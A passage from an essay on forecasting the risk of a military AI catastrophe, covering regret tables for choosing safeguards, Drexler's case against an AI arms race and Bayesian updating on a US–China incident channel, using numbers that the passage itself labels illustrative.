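| Plan | Risk 0.6% | Risk 2.2% | Risk 15.5% | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0.6 | 2.2 | 15.5 | 8.0 |
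| Safeguard | 1.3 | 2.1 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| Drastic limit | 6.1 | 6.2 | 7.6 | 5.5 |

The safeguard is the best choice whenever the risk is between 2% and 12.5%, and it is never far from the best outside that range. People who disagree about whether the risk is 3% or 8% can therefore still agree to buy it.

However, the analysts have already made a judgement about probability by choosing the columns. If they add one for a risk of 50%, the largest regret from the safeguard rises to 15, while that from the drastic limit stays at 5.5, so the recommendation switches to the drastic limit. The method requires less judgement from a panel than a full set of probabilities would, but somebody still has to decide whether 50% is believable enough to include.

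Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks the uncertainty is itself a reason to cooperate. In AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he argues that no government can be confident of winning, because none knows what AI will be able to do next or what its rival has built or stolen. Chinese hackers were inside critical American infrastructure for years before anyone discovered them in 2023. Weapons also tend to surprise both sides once a war starts. And if one side did become sure of victory, the other might attack before it was too late.

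Suppose, for illustration, that winning a race is worth 100, losing is worth −100, and a deal that both sides keep is worth 20 to each. If each side has an even chance of winning, a race is worth 0 on average and both prefer the deal. A government would need more than a 60% chance of winning to prefer the race, and if both believe their chances are that good, at least one is wrong. So far Drexler is right. But the two are still in a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that races while its rival holds back gets 100 instead of 20, and one that holds back while its rival races gets −100 instead of 0. Not knowing whether the rival is cheating therefore works against a deal, even though uncertainty about who would win favours one.

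Drexler's answer is verification that shows whether a rival is complying without exposing how its systems work. He suggests starting with joint work on verification methods, safety standards and defensive uses, which he calls zero-regret options. The term is a little too strong, since a joint project can leak secrets. But the downsides are small, which puts these steps near the top row of the table on safeguards, and governments can take them without settling how likely a catastrophe is.

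### Updating when an incident channel opens

An indicator is an observable event that is more likely under one future than under another. The opening of the incident channel that the United States and China have announced is a good candidate. Before knowing whether the channel will open, the forecaster writes down what will count as opening, for instance that both governments confirm a test message by a set date, and estimates how likely that is under each future.

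Say she gives it 80% under cooperative control, 50% under limited competition and 30% under arms racing. If the channel opens, she multiplies each path's probability by the chance of the channel on that path:

- control, 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.160
- limited competition, 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.175
- racing, 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.135

These add up to 0.470, and dividing each by that total gives her new probabilities. A colleague who thinks rivals open such channels on almost any path might use 80%, 70% and 60% instead.

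| Path (all inputs invented) | Before | After, with 80/50/30 | After, with 80/70/60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative control | 20% | 34% | 24% |
| Limited competition | 35% | 37% | 36% |
| Arms racing | 45% | 29% | 40% |
| Risk of catastrophe over ten years | 2.2% | 1.7% | 2.1% |

The same event moves racing from the most likely scenario to the least likely for one forecaster, but barely changes its probability for the colleague. Only the ratios between the chances of the event under the three scenarios matter, so 8%, 5% and 3% would have given the same result as 80%, 50% and 30%. The colleague's estimates fit the history better, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles for another 25 years.

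Replacing the numbers with words would hide most of this. On the American scale, the first forecaster would now have to call all three paths "unlikely", even though one of them must happen.

The two forecasters also end up on opposite sides of the 2% threshold, so one would refuse the safeguard and the other would buy it. At the first forecaster's risk estimate, buying it loses about 0.17 units on average, and at her colleague's it gains about 0.03. When both estimates are close to the threshold, either decision is nearly as good as the other, and time is better spent on the hazard under racing than on settling the disagreement.

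So far the channel has served only as evidence about the path, but it could also make a catastrophe less likely. If it cut the risk on every path by a tenth, the two totals would fall to 1.5% and 1.8%, and neither forecaster would buy. She should record this reduction as a separate change to the hazards so that nobody counts it twice.

If the deadline passes without a channel, that is also evidence, and the first forecaster would move to 8% for control, 33% for limited competition and 59% for racing. People who update only when something happens will gradually assign too much probability to whichever future produces more announcements.

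Further indicators must be added carefully, because diplomatic events tend to occur together. Suppose the two governments later hold a joint exercise of the channel, and the forecaster again uses 80%, 50% and 30%. Treating the exercise as fresh evidence raises the probability of control from 34% to 50%. But if governments that open a channel always hold an exercise, it adds no evidence and the probability should stay at 34%. She has to estimate how likely the exercise is on each path *given that the channel is already open*.

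The best indicators are actions that a racing government would hate to take. Admitting foreign inspectors to a military data centre might have a 30% chance under cooperative control, 3% under limited competition and 1% under racing. It probably won't happen, but if it did, the probability of cooperative control would rise from 20% to 80%. A government gives up much less by opening a telephone line, so that step is weaker evidence of its intentions.

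### What to print beside the number

A short statement can hold most of what a reader needs. This one describes the illustrative tree, and its panel and dissenters are as invented as its inputs:

> There is about a 2% chance that a military AI catastrophe begins between 2031 and 2040, if today's safeguards stay as they are. A catastrophe means at least a million deaths within two years, with military AI among the causes. The yearly hazard in an arms race is our own judgement, and making it ten times lower or higher changes the result to 0.6% or 15.5%. The path probabilities are averages of estimates from a 20-member panel. Two of the five authors would put the total below 0.5%, because they expect leaders to disbelieve a machine's warning.

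The statement gives "about 2%" because the second digit of 2.2% means nothing when one input could be off by a factor of ten. It also explains where its range comes from. Barrett and colleagues' range described the spread of a computer's draws. The statement's range shows how the total changes as one input varies, and a spread of expert opinions would be a third kind of range. Readers will compare the three as if they were the same unless each is labeled.

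The clause about today's safeguards is easy to forget. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used asteroids to explain why it matters. If astronomers found a large one heading for Earth, governments would try to deflect it, so a forecast of an impact that included their efforts might be close to zero. Cancelling the deflection programme because of that forecast would be absurd. An estimate meant to help decide on a safeguard must leave that safeguard out. This is hard for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, which can't be cleanly separated from safety work. Forecasters can at least list which measures they assumed.

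Forecasters should label each input as counted, modelled, supplied by a panel or made up. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly ask for a clear account of the process and the evidence. They praise the 2022 tournament for providing one, and say officials should ignore surveys that publish only an average.

Comparing a probability to a familiar event also helps, because people interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. An official who sees 2% in a decade beside that figure might dismiss it, but might reconsider on learning that it is about the chance of drawing one particular card from a full pack.

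The statement should include the dissenters' reasons because they can be checked sooner than the forecast. If two authors expect leaders to disbelieve a machine's warning, an exercise with real officials could test that within a year. Before the exercise, the authors should agree on how often the officials would have to believe a false alarm for those two to raise their estimate.
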